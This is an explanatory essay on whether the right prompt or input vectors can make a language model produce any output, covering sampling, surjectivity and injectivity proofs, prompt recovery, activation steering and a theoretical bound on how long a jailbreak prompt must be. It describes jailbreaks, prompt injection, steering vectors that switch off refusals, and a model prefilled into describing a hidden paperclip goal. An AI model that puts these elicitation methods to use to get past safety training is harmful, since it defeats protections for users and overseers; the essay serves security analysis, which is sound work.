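# Can the right prompt make a language model produce any output, and what does the answer mean for security?

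## How weights, prompt and sampling produce an output

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, called the prompt, it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Those likelihoods depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Because the model assigns some probability to every text anyone could type, people often say that the weights already contain every output and that the right prompt will produce it. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with building weapons. If there is always a prompt that produces the refused text anyway, training alone cannot make a model safe.

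People who disagree about whether the right prompt can make a language model produce any output often mean different things by the claim. Most of these differences come from a few steps of arithmetic inside the model.

### From prompt to scores

A model works on numbers, so a small program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, give a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens for the Llama models and 65,536 for the Falcon models. A table inside the model holds one list of numbers, a vector, for every token in the vocabulary. The model looks up each token of the prompt there, so a prompt of ten tokens becomes ten vectors. (Nothing in the later steps requires that the vectors come from the table. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can feed in any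 vectors at all. Researchers call that a soft prompt, as opposed to a text prompt made of tokens.)

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, write one layer of OpenAI's GPT-3 in two lines, which come down to this:

c = Attention(Norm(a)) + a

b = MLP(Norm(c)) + c

Here *a* stands for the vectors that enter the layer and *b* for the vectors that leave it. Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. For every position in the text, attention computes a weighted average of information from that position and all earlier ones. This is the step that moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. The plus signs mean that each step adds to a vector instead of overwriting it.

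After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary token. That gives one score for every token, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of token *i* is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

with one term in the sum for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again, until it picks a special end marker or hits a length limit.

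### Why every text is possible

The exponential function is positive for every number, however negative, so softmax can make a token extremely unlikely but never gives it zero probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, so it is also positive. If the program draws each next token at random according to these probabilities (plain sampling), every text has some chance of being produced, whatever the prompt. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes that this holds even for continuations that make no sense.

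Training also leads a model to give every token at least a small probability. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out that the penalty for each token in the training text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so it would be infinite if the model had ruled out a token that then appeared.

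The argument fails in extreme cases because computers round numbers. A standard 32-bit floating-point number cannot hold a positive value much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token gets a probability of exactly zero if its logit is lower than the highest logit by well over 100.

A probability above zero is very weak evidence that anyone will ever see a text, because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible texts of 100 tokens. Even ordinary texts have tiny probabilities. If a model gives each token in a sensible 100-token paragraph a probability of 30%, the whole paragraph has a probability of about 10⁻⁵².

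### How decoding rules cut texts off

Plain sampling tends to produce bad prose. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) attributes this to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together are sampled too often. The usual remedy is truncation, in which the program keeps an allowed set of tokens at each step, sets the probability of all others to exactly zero and scales up the allowed tokens' probabilities so that they add to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so each prompt has one fixed output. Temperature makes the distribution flatter or sharper but removes no tokens unless it is set to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding.

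Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and produces outputs of two tokens. For some prompt, the logits of A, B and C for the first token are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The logits for the second token depend on the first. In the same order, they are 1, 2 and 0 after A, 2, 0 and 1 after B, and 0, 1 and 2 after C. There are nine possible texts, and the probability of each is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of its second token given the first.

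| Text | Plain sampling | Top-k, k = 2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 44.3% | 53.4% | 100% |
| AA | 16.3% | 19.7% | 0 |
| BA | 16.3% | 19.7% | 0 |
| AC | 6.0% | 0 | 0 |
| BC | 6.0% | 7.2% | 0 |
| CC | 6.0% | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 2.2% | 0 | 0 |
| CB | 2.2% | 0 | 0 |
| CA | 0.8% | 0 | 0 |

Top-k leaves four texts and greedy decoding leaves one. AC and BC are equally likely under plain sampling, but top-k removes AC and keeps BC because it prunes tokens at each step, regardless of the probability of the whole text. Top-p with p = 0.9 leaves the same four texts in this example, and with p = 0.6 it leaves only AB.

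With real vocabularies the cut goes much deeper, and it hits sensible text as well as nonsense. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles and counted how often truncation would have removed the token the writer actually used. Keeping the top 10 tokens excluded 18% of the writers' choices. Keeping the top 50 excluded 8%, as did top-p at 0.9, and top-p at 0.95 still excluded 4%. At 8% per token, only about one human text of 100 tokens in 4,000 would survive whole if the exclusions were independent of each other. (They may well not be, as Garcés Arias and colleagues warn, so the figure is only a rough guide.)

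### Possible, reachable and findable

"Any output can be elicited" can mean at least three things:

- The output is possible: it has a probability above zero for some prompt.
- The output is reachable: greedy decoding produces it for at least one prompt.
- The output is findable: someone can actually obtain it with a stated amount of access, computation and queries.

Softmax guarantees only that an output is possible under plain sampling. Weighing the arguments about prompts and security requires keeping the three properties apart, because a proof about one is often used as evidence for another. In the toy case, all nine texts are possible, but the given prompt reaches only AB. CC is reachable only if some other prompt makes C the top choice at both steps.

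For some outputs, there may be no prompt that makes the model produce them under greedy decoding. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, study single tokens that can never get the highest score. In the simplest case, the token's row in the output matrix lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, so some other token always scores at least as high, whatever the input vector. Sampling can still produce such a token. Grivas et al. tested 7 language models and 143 translation models and found such tokens in 13 of the translation models, mostly rare junk entries in the vocabulary. Single tokens are therefore seldom unreachable, but a long text is harder to produce because every token in it has to score highest at its own step.

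Reachability also limits what sampling can do. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) call reachable outputs "accessible" and also allow soft prompts. They note that if greedy decoding cannot produce an output, that output never has a probability above 50% under random decoding. This is because each token in a text with a probability above 50% must itself have a probability above 50% at its own step, so each is the top choice and greedy decoding would have produced the text.

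It is harder to measure how often a prompt that produces a given output exists but can't be found. Bhargava and colleagues took snippets of Wikipedia text and searched for up to 10 tokens to put in front of each snippet so that a chosen target became the most likely next token. When the target was the token that came next in the original text, the search succeeded 97% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the most to the least likely token, it succeeded only 46% of the time with the model Falcon-7b, although some of the least likely tokens needed four added tokens or fewer. The remaining targets may be unreachable with 10 tokens, or the search may have missed a prompt that works.

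Jiang and Haghtalab prove that many common model designs are surjective, meaning that some input exists for every output, but they note that this does not guarantee that anyone can find the input with a feasible amount of computation. With repeated sampling, an output with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average. A script with a modest budget can make the million attempts needed for a one-in-a-million output, but nobody can make the 10⁵² attempts needed for an output with probability 10⁻⁵². Working out p for a rare output is itself a hard problem.

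### What the output depends on besides the weights

A model's output depends on its weights, the prompt, the decoding settings and, under sampling, the random seed, which is the number that starts the random-number generator. The weights determine a function from prompts to probabilities, so the common claim that they determine the output is incomplete. Many products also add search results, files or tool results to the text that the model continues, and the output then depends on those too.

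Fixing all of this still does not guarantee the same output each time. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, with the temperature at zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

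The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts the large numbers first it gets 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, the batch size changes with traffic, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip plays no part, since the same batch gives identical results every time. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had pointed to that scheduling. When the lab used routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers came out the same, which supports its account. In a test with a smaller model, this fix increased the time for 1,000 requests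 from 26 seconds to 42.

Rounding changes the choice of token only where the leading candidates are close. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with greedy decoding in two 16-bit number formats. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and the task. With the small model TinyLlama, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 where outputs split, compared with 5.9 for comparable prompts where they agreed. One changed token then alters everything after it. Yuan and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across 12 hardware set-ups, and that the variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

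The greedy output of a prompt depends on the machine and its load, so a prompt that only just produces some text in one setting may fail in another. But rounding differences do not make the model produce texts that are far less probable than its usual output.

### What an attacker can change

How much of the space someone can search depends on which parts of this process they control.

- Text only. The attacker types prompts, or plants text in a web page or email that a model will later read. Anyone with a chatbot account has this much.
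- Decoding settings. Some companies let programmers set the temperature, top-k and top-p, and others have closed this off. Anthropic returns an error for non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Moonshot AI fixes top-p at 0.95 for its model kimi-k2.6. The settings can also affect protections: according to Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack the company's watermark if the customer changes them.
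- Input vectors. Someone who runs the model can use soft prompts, which cover everything that text prompts can do and more. A proof that no soft prompt produces an output therefore covers text as well, but a soft prompt that works need not correspond to any text.
- The weights themselves. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it until it stops refusing. They can also calculate which changes to a prompt would make a target output more likely, which speeds up the search for text prompts a great deal.

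This matters to security people because they judge a defence by how hard it is to get past. They worry about jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and about prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them against its user's wishes. If a harmful output is merely possible, the danger depends on how often it occurs. A service that answers a billion requests a day will produce a one-in-a-billion output about once a day with no attacker involved. If the output is reachable, whoever finds the prompt can reuse it and pass it on. Whether a defence holds against an amateur, a criminal group or a government then depends on how hard that prompt is to find. Developers mostly test a model by trying prompts and checking the outputs, and Jiang and Haghtalab urge caution about calling a model safe on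 that evidence, especially where attackers can use inputs far outside normal use.

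## The view that some input produces every output

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for GPT-style stacks of layers, no matter how the developer trained them, every possible output has an input that produces it. This is the strongest form of the claim that the right input can make a model produce anything. But the inputs and outputs in their theorems are lists of vectors, and the implications for text are much less clear.

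A function *f* is surjective if every target *y* has some input *x* with f(x) = y. Doubling is surjective on the real numbers because every *y* is twice y/2, but squaring is not, because no real number has a square of −1.

Some designs are surjective with most weight settings but not all. For example, an attention layer whose weights are all zero outputs zero for every input. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call a design "almost always surjective" if the exceptions among its weight settings form a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume in the space of all settings, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. (Their definition also allows each network to miss a measure-zero set of outputs.) They argue that the data, the optimiser and other details of training make the final weights effectively a random draw, so the probability that the weights are among the exceptions is zero.

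One possible objection is that training is not random in this way and tends to favour special weights, such as low-rank matrices, which map some directions to zero. The reply is that trained matrices are only approximately low-rank. They shrink some directions a great deal but none to exactly zero, so every output still has an input that produces it, though perhaps a very large or strange one. The objection does not apply to GPT-style layers, because the central theorem holds for all their possible weights.

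### Why one layer can produce any vector

The proof relies almost entirely on the fact that each step of a GPT layer can add only a limited amount to its input, because it normalises the input first.

Suppose a layer takes a single number *x* and returns x + h(x), where *h* is a continuous function with values between −3 and 3. The layer can return any number, such as 10. At x = 7 it returns at most 7 + 3 = 10, and at x = 13 it returns at least 13 − 3 = 10. Because the output varies continuously with *x*, it must equal 10 at some *x* from 7 to 13. The same argument works for any other number, and for whatever *h* training produces, as long as *h* stays continuous and within those limits. Without the "x +", the layer could return only numbers from −3 to 3.

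With many dimensions, the output can get from one end to the other without passing through the target, so the argument needs another form. An input that gives 10 satisfies x = 10 − h(x). The function 10 − h(x) always lies between 7 and 13, so it maps the interval from 7 to 13 into itself. The input we want is a fixed point of this function, which is a number that the function maps to itself.

Theorem 3.1 of Jiang and Haghtalab concerns a layer g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x, where *x* is a vector with *d* entries and *f* is any continuous function, such as an MLP. LN is layer normalisation:

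LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − x̄) / (‖x − x̄‖/√d) + β

Here x̄ is the average of the entries of *x*, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and γ and β are trained vectors. Real models add a small constant to the denominator, which keeps LN continuous where all entries of *x* are equal. The proof goes as follows.

1. Dividing x − x̄ by its own length and multiplying by √d gives a vector of length √d. So LN(x) is never longer than √d‖γ‖ + ‖β‖, however long *x* is.
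2. A continuous function has bounded values on a bounded, closed region. So there is a number *M* such that f(LN(x)) is never longer than *M*.
3. Choose any target *y* and define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of F(x) is at most ‖y‖ + M.
4. Let R = ‖y‖ + M + 1. Then F sends the ball of radius *R* around the origin into itself.
5. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous function from a ball into itself has a fixed point. So there is an x* with F(x*) = x*.
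6. This means x* = y − f(LN(x*)). Moving the last term to the other side gives f(LN(x*)) + x* = y, so x* is an input that produces *y*.

Brouwer's theorem implies, for example, that if someone crumples a sheet of paper and drops it back inside its original outline, some point of the sheet ends up directly above where it started.

The theorem extends to a whole sequence if we join the sequence's *n* vectors end to end into a single vector with *nd* entries and repeat the steps. This is necessary for an attention step because its output at each position also depends on earlier positions.

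Step 6 also shows that the input lies within distance *M* of the target, just as the input for 10 lay between 7 and 13. The layer can produce *y* mainly because its input is already close to *y* and is added to the output unchanged. Training affects only the correction that *f* adds. Jiang and Haghtalab note that the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is surjective. A network with random weights is too, so surjectivity is not a sign of capability.

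### From single layers to whole models

Attention and MLPs can each fail to reach every output on their own. Attention only averages vectors. With some trained matrices, a longer vector gets less weight in its own average, so the average stays small, and if the first output of a two-token sequence is short, the second cannot be very long. In a two-layer MLP, the ReLU activation function turns negative numbers into zero. If all the weights that feed one output entry are positive, that entry can never fall below a fixed floor. GeLU, the smoother function in GPT-3, dips only slightly below zero, so it also creates a floor. For both components, the weight settings that cause failure have positive volume, so neither component is almost always surjective.

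Linear attention, a cheaper variant without the softmax, is almost always surjective. Jiang and Haghtalab treat its simplest form, Retention. For a single input vector *a* and trained matrices *K*, *Q* and *V*, the output is

b = (aᵀKᵀQa) Va

Doubling *a* multiplies *b* by eight, so outputs can grow without limit, and for one position the equation has an explicit solution. At later positions the problem is to solve Mx + (xᵀNx)x = y for *x*, where the matrices *M* and *N* depend on the weights and the earlier vectors. This has no convenient formula, so the proof uses Brouwer degree, a signed count of solutions that stays the same while a function changes gradually, as long as no solution crosses the edge of the region. Reversing the sign of *x* reverses the sign of the left-hand side. The count is odd for functions with this property, so it cannot be zero and a solution must exist.

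In a GPT layer, however, each step normalises its input first and adds the original input back at the end, so both steps are surjective by the sequence version of Theorem 3.1. To get a chosen output from the whole stack, one works backwards from the last layer. Some input to that layer gives the output, that input becomes the target for the layer below, and so on down to the first layer. The argument uses only the fact that normalisation is continuous and bounded, so it also covers RMSNorm, the simpler version in the Llama models.

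Some older designs normalise after adding a layer's input back to its output, so the results always lie on a fixed surface and the layer cannot produce every vector. For one kind of MLP, Jiang and Haghtalab show that such a layer almost always reaches the whole surface, but they leave open what happens when several such layers are stacked.

### A 2025 news sentence from GPT-2

Jiang and Haghtalab tried this on a real model, GPT-2. Their target was a sentence of nearly 40 words from a *New York Times* article of May 12, 2025, about an agreement between the United States and China. The sentence could not have been in GPT-2's training data, because OpenAI released the model in 2019.

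They searched for the input vectors one position at a time. Each search began with a vector of zeros and took 200 steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce an error. The error was the distance between the last layer's output at that position and the vector of the desired token. Attention in GPT-2 uses only the current and earlier positions, so finding a later vector did not change the outputs already in place. The whole sentence took 6 minutes, or about 8 seconds per token, on an A100, a data-centre chip. The method isn't guaranteed to succeed, but they report that it almost never failed on other sentences.

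They conclude that in a copyright dispute, a model's output of a sentence from a protected text does not alone prove that the model learned the sentence in training, especially if someone chose unusual inputs. In the GPT-2 test, the input vectors supplied the sentence, much as a user supplies the text when asking a chatbot to repeat it.

### Why this is more than a positive probability

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability after every prompt, but greedy decoding selects only the most probable token, so it will never choose one with a probability of one in a trillion. Surjectivity is a stronger property because it lets someone choose the final vector, and therefore which token is most probable.

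Call the final vector *b*. Jiang and Haghtalab consider a token whose own row in the output matrix, used as *b*, gives it a higher score than any other token. Say the scores of three tokens are then 1, 0.5 and 0. Softmax gives the first token 50.6%. If *b* is ten times as long, the scores are 10, 5 and 0 and the first token gets 99.3%. At twenty times the length it gets more than 99.99%. Since the network can produce every vector, it can produce these long ones too, so some input makes the token the greedy choice by as wide a margin as one likes. (Many models, including GPT-2, normalise the final vector once more before computing scores. This limits its length, so the probability cannot get arbitrarily close to 1.)

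So if soft prompts count as prompts, the theorem implies that for any token, except the rare ones that can never get the top score, some prompt makes the model produce it.

### Where generating text differs

The theorem assumes that someone can choose the input vectors freely. A chatbot user can't do this, because every token's vector comes from the model's fixed table. The vectors that Jiang and Haghtalab found for GPT-2 need not be in that table, or even close to any vector in it. There are also only finitely many text prompts up to any given length, and counting arguments use this fact to conclude that most long outputs have no prompt that produces them.

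The GPT-2 test also took its output sentence from all positions in a single run. An input of 45 vectors gave 45 output vectors, each of which decoded to one token. In normal use, each run yields only one token, decoded from the output at the last position. After the prompt ends, each new input comes from the model's own previous output, and the attacker no longer chooses any inputs.

Jiang and Haghtalab show in Theorem B.3 that this breaks the result after just two steps. They consider a model that reads a prompt, produces a vector b₁, takes b₁ as its next input and produces b₂. Each layer changes the vector at a given position by at most a fixed amount. Adding up these amounts over all layers gives a number *C* such that the whole stack never moves a vector by more than *C*. Since b₁ is the input that leads to b₂,

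‖b₂ − b₁‖ ≤ C

No prompt can produce two successive vectors that are further apart than this, so the two-step map is never surjective, whatever the weights and however long the prompt. In the one-dimensional example, where the layer adds at most 3, the output 0 cannot be followed by 10. Someone who could choose both inputs could produce those outputs with one input near 0 and one near 10. Adding the input to the layer's result makes every vector reachable in one pass, but it also keeps each output within a fixed distance of the previous one, which serves as its input.

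B.3 shows that the proof for a single pass does not extend to generation, but it leaves open whether any texts are unreachable. A chatbot turns b₁ into a token and feeds back that token's vector instead of b₁ itself, and vast numbers of different vectors lead to the same token. Proving that a two-token text is unreachable would therefore require ruling out every pair of final vectors that decodes to it, and B.3 does not do this for any text.

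Jiang and Haghtalab consider a transformer that controls a robot and gets a new observation before every action. Each action therefore has its own input, and one can solve for the inputs one after another, as in the GPT-2 test. They prove that for almost any sequence of actions, some sequence of observations produces it. An attacker who controlled all of the robot's sensor readings would be in a much stronger position than one who can supply only a single prompt.

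### No method for finding the input

Brouwer's theorem states that a fixed point exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Jiang and Haghtalab accept that the search may be intractable in the worst case. They don't find this reassuring, because an attacker needs to succeed on only some harmful outputs and may have a lot of computing power. They add that people keep finding jailbreaks, so the search is seldom too hard in practice. This is a fair observation, but most of those jailbreaks are text prompts, which the theorem does not cover, so they would be equally good evidence that attacks can be found if the theorem did not exist.

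The method for GPT-2 also requires the attacker to supply the target text, so it cannot provide instructions that the attacker does not already know. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore rate the risk as moderate for language and higher for robots, since an attacker may well know which path a drone must take to hit something.

Their main counterexample is a partial target. Many jailbreaks aim only to make the model begin its answer cooperatively, and the model then supplies the rest. The opening tells the attacker nothing new, but it makes a harmful continuation much more likely. They say it is an open question how much of an output someone has to fix in advance before the model fills in the remainder. Surjectivity does not affect that remainder, which depends on what the model learned.

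### A different property: no two prompts share a state

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different text prompts almost surely lead to different internal states. This does not imply that every state or every output has a prompt that produces it. Doubling whole numbers, for example, is injective, meaning that no two inputs share an output, but it is not surjective onto the whole numbers, because it never gives 7. In the same way, every prompt can have its own internal state while almost all conceivable states belong to no prompt. "Invertible" in the title means that one can work backwards from a state that came from a prompt to that prompt.

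Nikolaou and colleagues' proof uses a property of the smooth functions that make up a transformer. For any two prompts, the distance between their final states is such a function of the weights, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero. One example of weights that give the two prompts different final states rules out the first case. They then show that a finite number of ordinary training steps cannot move randomly chosen starting weights into that set of measure zero. They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model they tested.

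The SipIt algorithm uses this result to recover prompts from a model's internal states at every position of one layer. It tries tokens for the first position until one produces the right state, fixes that token and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Companies that store or transmit such states are therefore in effect handling their users' text.

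Recovering the prompt is much harder with only the state at the last position. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to rebuild 512-token inputs from that one vector. The decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right for a transformer trained to predict the next token, barely above the 4.7% for an untrained one, and 33.5% for a transformer trained to reproduce its input. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the vector almost surely identifies the prompt, but Badger's decoders could extract very little of it with about a day's training on a modern chip. Here too, we can't infer much about how much computation it takes to find an answer from a proof that the answer exists.

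Injectivity does not help determine which texts a model can produce, because two prompts with different states often lead to the same answer.

### How much holds for text prompts

An earlier paper, *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023), dealt with text from the start. It applied control theory, the mathematics of steering a system into a chosen state, and limited its claim to "meaningful sentences", which someone could have written on the internet, rather than random strings of tokens. The paper calls a model controllable if, for every such sentence, some starting input makes the model produce it with a probability close to one. In a conversation, the user can also steer the model at every turn.

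Soatto and colleagues conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable, but this depends on an unproven assumption. Their theorems link control over the last few tokens to whether certain functions inside the model are surjective, or both surjective and injective. They postulate that real models have these properties, call the postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say that testing it would take experiments far beyond what was feasible. Jiang and Haghtalab later proved surjectivity for vectors, but the postulate is about sentences, so their proof does not establish it. Soatto and colleagues suggest that controllability could also help defenders, because designers could steer the model away from bad states before it reaches them.

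There is direct evidence that changing a model's internal vectors can put it into states that no text prompt can produce. Researchers with access to a model's weights can "steer" it by adding a fixed vector to its internal states while it runs. A single vector is sometimes enough to turn off refusals, which people often cite as proof that safety training is brittle. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no text prompt can put the model into the same states as steering does. The states that prompts can produce are a countable set of isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered state will practically never be one of them. This holds for random vectors and for those that researchers compute from the model's own states in the usual way. Even if someone designs a vector to match a prompt's state exactly at one position,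 the steered and prompted states will almost surely differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three small open models. For every prompt on every model, it recovered the prompt from normal states but failed at the first token on steered states. The closest text to a steered state was usually the original prompt, which the model still refused. The researchers also compared a simple text attack with steering on 572 harmful requests. The text attack worked on 93% of the requests with the standard Llama-3-8B and on none with a version trained to withstand disturbances to its internal states. Steering still worked on 91% with that version. So a user who can only type may not be able to exploit a weakness found by steering, although the failure of one text attack is little evidence that others would fail.

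The theorem in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* offers limited reassurance because it concerns only exact equality between prompted and steered internal states. A prompt that brings the model very close to a steered state might produce the same words, and the paper leaves the question of closeness to future work. A prompt can also produce the same behaviour through quite different states. Mishra and colleagues found that some text prompts overcame refusals in Llama-3.2-1B while moving the internal states further from the steered ones. The theorem undermines the inference that if steering can produce a behaviour, a text prompt can too, but it does not show that no such prompt exists.

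Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that safety training is not a sufficient defence on its own, and contrast it with filters that check a model's output. Their proof fully supports this conclusion for an attacker who can feed in any vectors, since no amount of training removes the inputs that produce unwanted outputs. But such an attacker usually has the weights and could retrain the model instead, so the attack described by the theorem adds little practical danger. Models that accept images are an intermediate case, because an image gives an attacker much finer control over the input vectors than a choice of tokens does, though nobody has shown that images can produce every vector.

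The conclusion does not follow from the theorem for text prompts. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge this when they discuss language models, and suggest that this limit may be good news. Elsewhere they write that, with enough information and computing power, "an attacker can elicit any behavior from the model", but their proof does not show this for an attacker who can only type text. Safety training may still be insufficient against text prompts, but the reason to think so is that people keep breaking it with them, as they did before anyone had proved anything about surjectivity.

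## The view that a long enough prompt brings out any behaviour left in the model

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) deals directly with text prompts, and with kinds of behaviour instead of exact texts. This is closer to what attackers want than a proof about one chosen sentence, because someone who wants a model to be abusive or to help with a crime seldom cares about the precise wording. The main theorem is that if a distinct, badly behaved part survives in a model, however small, some text prompt makes the whole model behave like that part. With plausible numbers, the prompt is only a few sentences long.

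### Splitting a model into two parts

Wolf and colleagues call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. For each kind of behaviour, such as politeness or honesty, they assume a function *B* that gives every text a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Aligning a model means raising its expected score after a prompt, which is the average score of its possible next sentences, weighted by their probabilities. If 99% of a model's replies are polite and score +1, and 1% are insulting and score −1, its expected score is 0.98.

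They then write the probability that the unprompted model gives to any text as a weighted sum:

P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text)

Web text has many sources, some polite and some vicious, so one can think of a model that imitates the whole web as a blend of imitations of each source. Sorting the sources into two groups splits the blend into an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊. α is the weight of P₋ before anyone types anything.

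This is a mathematical version of a popular picture of language models as collections of characters, or personas. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the picture in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit the idea to several writers from 2022 onwards. In their account, a model first learns to simulate all sorts of people, fictional characters and AI systems, and later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. When they wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to describe the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal, and think the model drew on a familiar character that fitted the text. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the picture explains. The picture doesn't require a weighted sum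 with fixed weights, as Wolf and colleagues' proof does.

### How a prompt shifts the balance

The weight α applies only before the prompt. Once there is a prompt, the rules of probability (Bayes' theorem) give each part a new weight that depends on how well it would have predicted that prompt:

odds of P₋ after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

A sentence common in the ill-behaved part and rare in the well-behaved part therefore raises the odds of P₋. Suppose α is e⁻²⁰ (about one in 485 million) and each sentence of the prompt is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely under P₋ as under P₊.

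| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of P₋ to P₊ | Share of P₋ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 485 million | 0.0000002% |
| 1 | 1 to 22,000 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

The odds grow by the same factor with each added sentence, but the behaviour changes almost all at once. A tester who tried only one-sentence prompts of this kind would find nearly every reply well behaved.

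### The length of the prompt

Theorem 1 of Wolf and colleagues uses three more quantities:

- β measures how easy it is to tell the parts apart. Take text that P₋ produces and compute, for each next sentence, the logarithm of its probability under P₋ divided by its probability under P₊. The average of this logarithm, known as the KL divergence, must stay above β however much text has gone before.
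- γ is a negative number that measures how bad P₋ is. After every possible prompt, the expected score of P₋ must be at most γ.
- ε is the margin of error. The attacker wants the whole model's expected score to fall below γ + ε.

If P₋ and P₊ meet these conditions, a prompt that achieves this exists, and its length in sentences is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

with natural logarithms. The proof is short:

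1. Draw *n* sentences from P₋. On average, the logarithm of P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt) is more than βn. At least one sequence must do as well as the average, so take that one as the prompt.
2. After this prompt, the whole model's expected score differs from that of P₋ by at most 2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(prompt)/P₋(prompt).
3. Choose *n* so that P₊(prompt)/P₋(prompt) is at most αε/4. This requires βn to be at least log(4/αε), which gives the length in the theorem. The difference in step 2 is then smaller than ε.
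4. P₋ scores at most γ, so the whole model scores below γ + ε.

With log 1/α = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10 = 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If a developer makes the ill-behaved part 22,000 times rarer, log 1/α rises to 30 and the result to 3.4, so the attacker needs a fourth sentence. Making bad behaviour rarer therefore greatly reduces how often ordinary users see it, but barely lengthens the prompt an attacker needs. Making the two parts harder to tell apart would lengthen the prompt more, since halving β doubles its length.

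### System prompts, conversations and picking the best reply

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common situations, with some extra assumptions for the first two.

Many companies put a system prompt with instructions to behave well before the user's text. This counts as evidence for P₊ that the attacker has to outweigh, so the length of the attack grows in proportion to the system prompt. By the paper's estimates for one model, a ten-sentence system prompt would add about 20 sentences to the length at which the attack is guaranteed to work. That is an upper bound, and in the paper's experiment a protective prompt delayed the loss of alignment by only about one sentence.

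In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the text it reads. Refusals are typical of the well-behaved part of the model, so each one makes the next more likely. The user can still bring out the unwanted behaviour, but has to write extra text in proportion to the total length of the model's replies.

A company can also generate *n* replies to each prompt and return the one with the best score. A bad reply then gets through only if all *n* are bad, so the attacker has to bring the share of P₋ closer to 100%. This adds log n to the sum in the brackets. For a thousand replies and β = 10, the additional length is 0.7 of a sentence, even though the proof assumes a scorer that never mistakes a bad reply for a good one. (The proof also assumes that the company always returns one of the replies. It does not cover a filter that can withhold them all.)

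### The experiments on Llama 2

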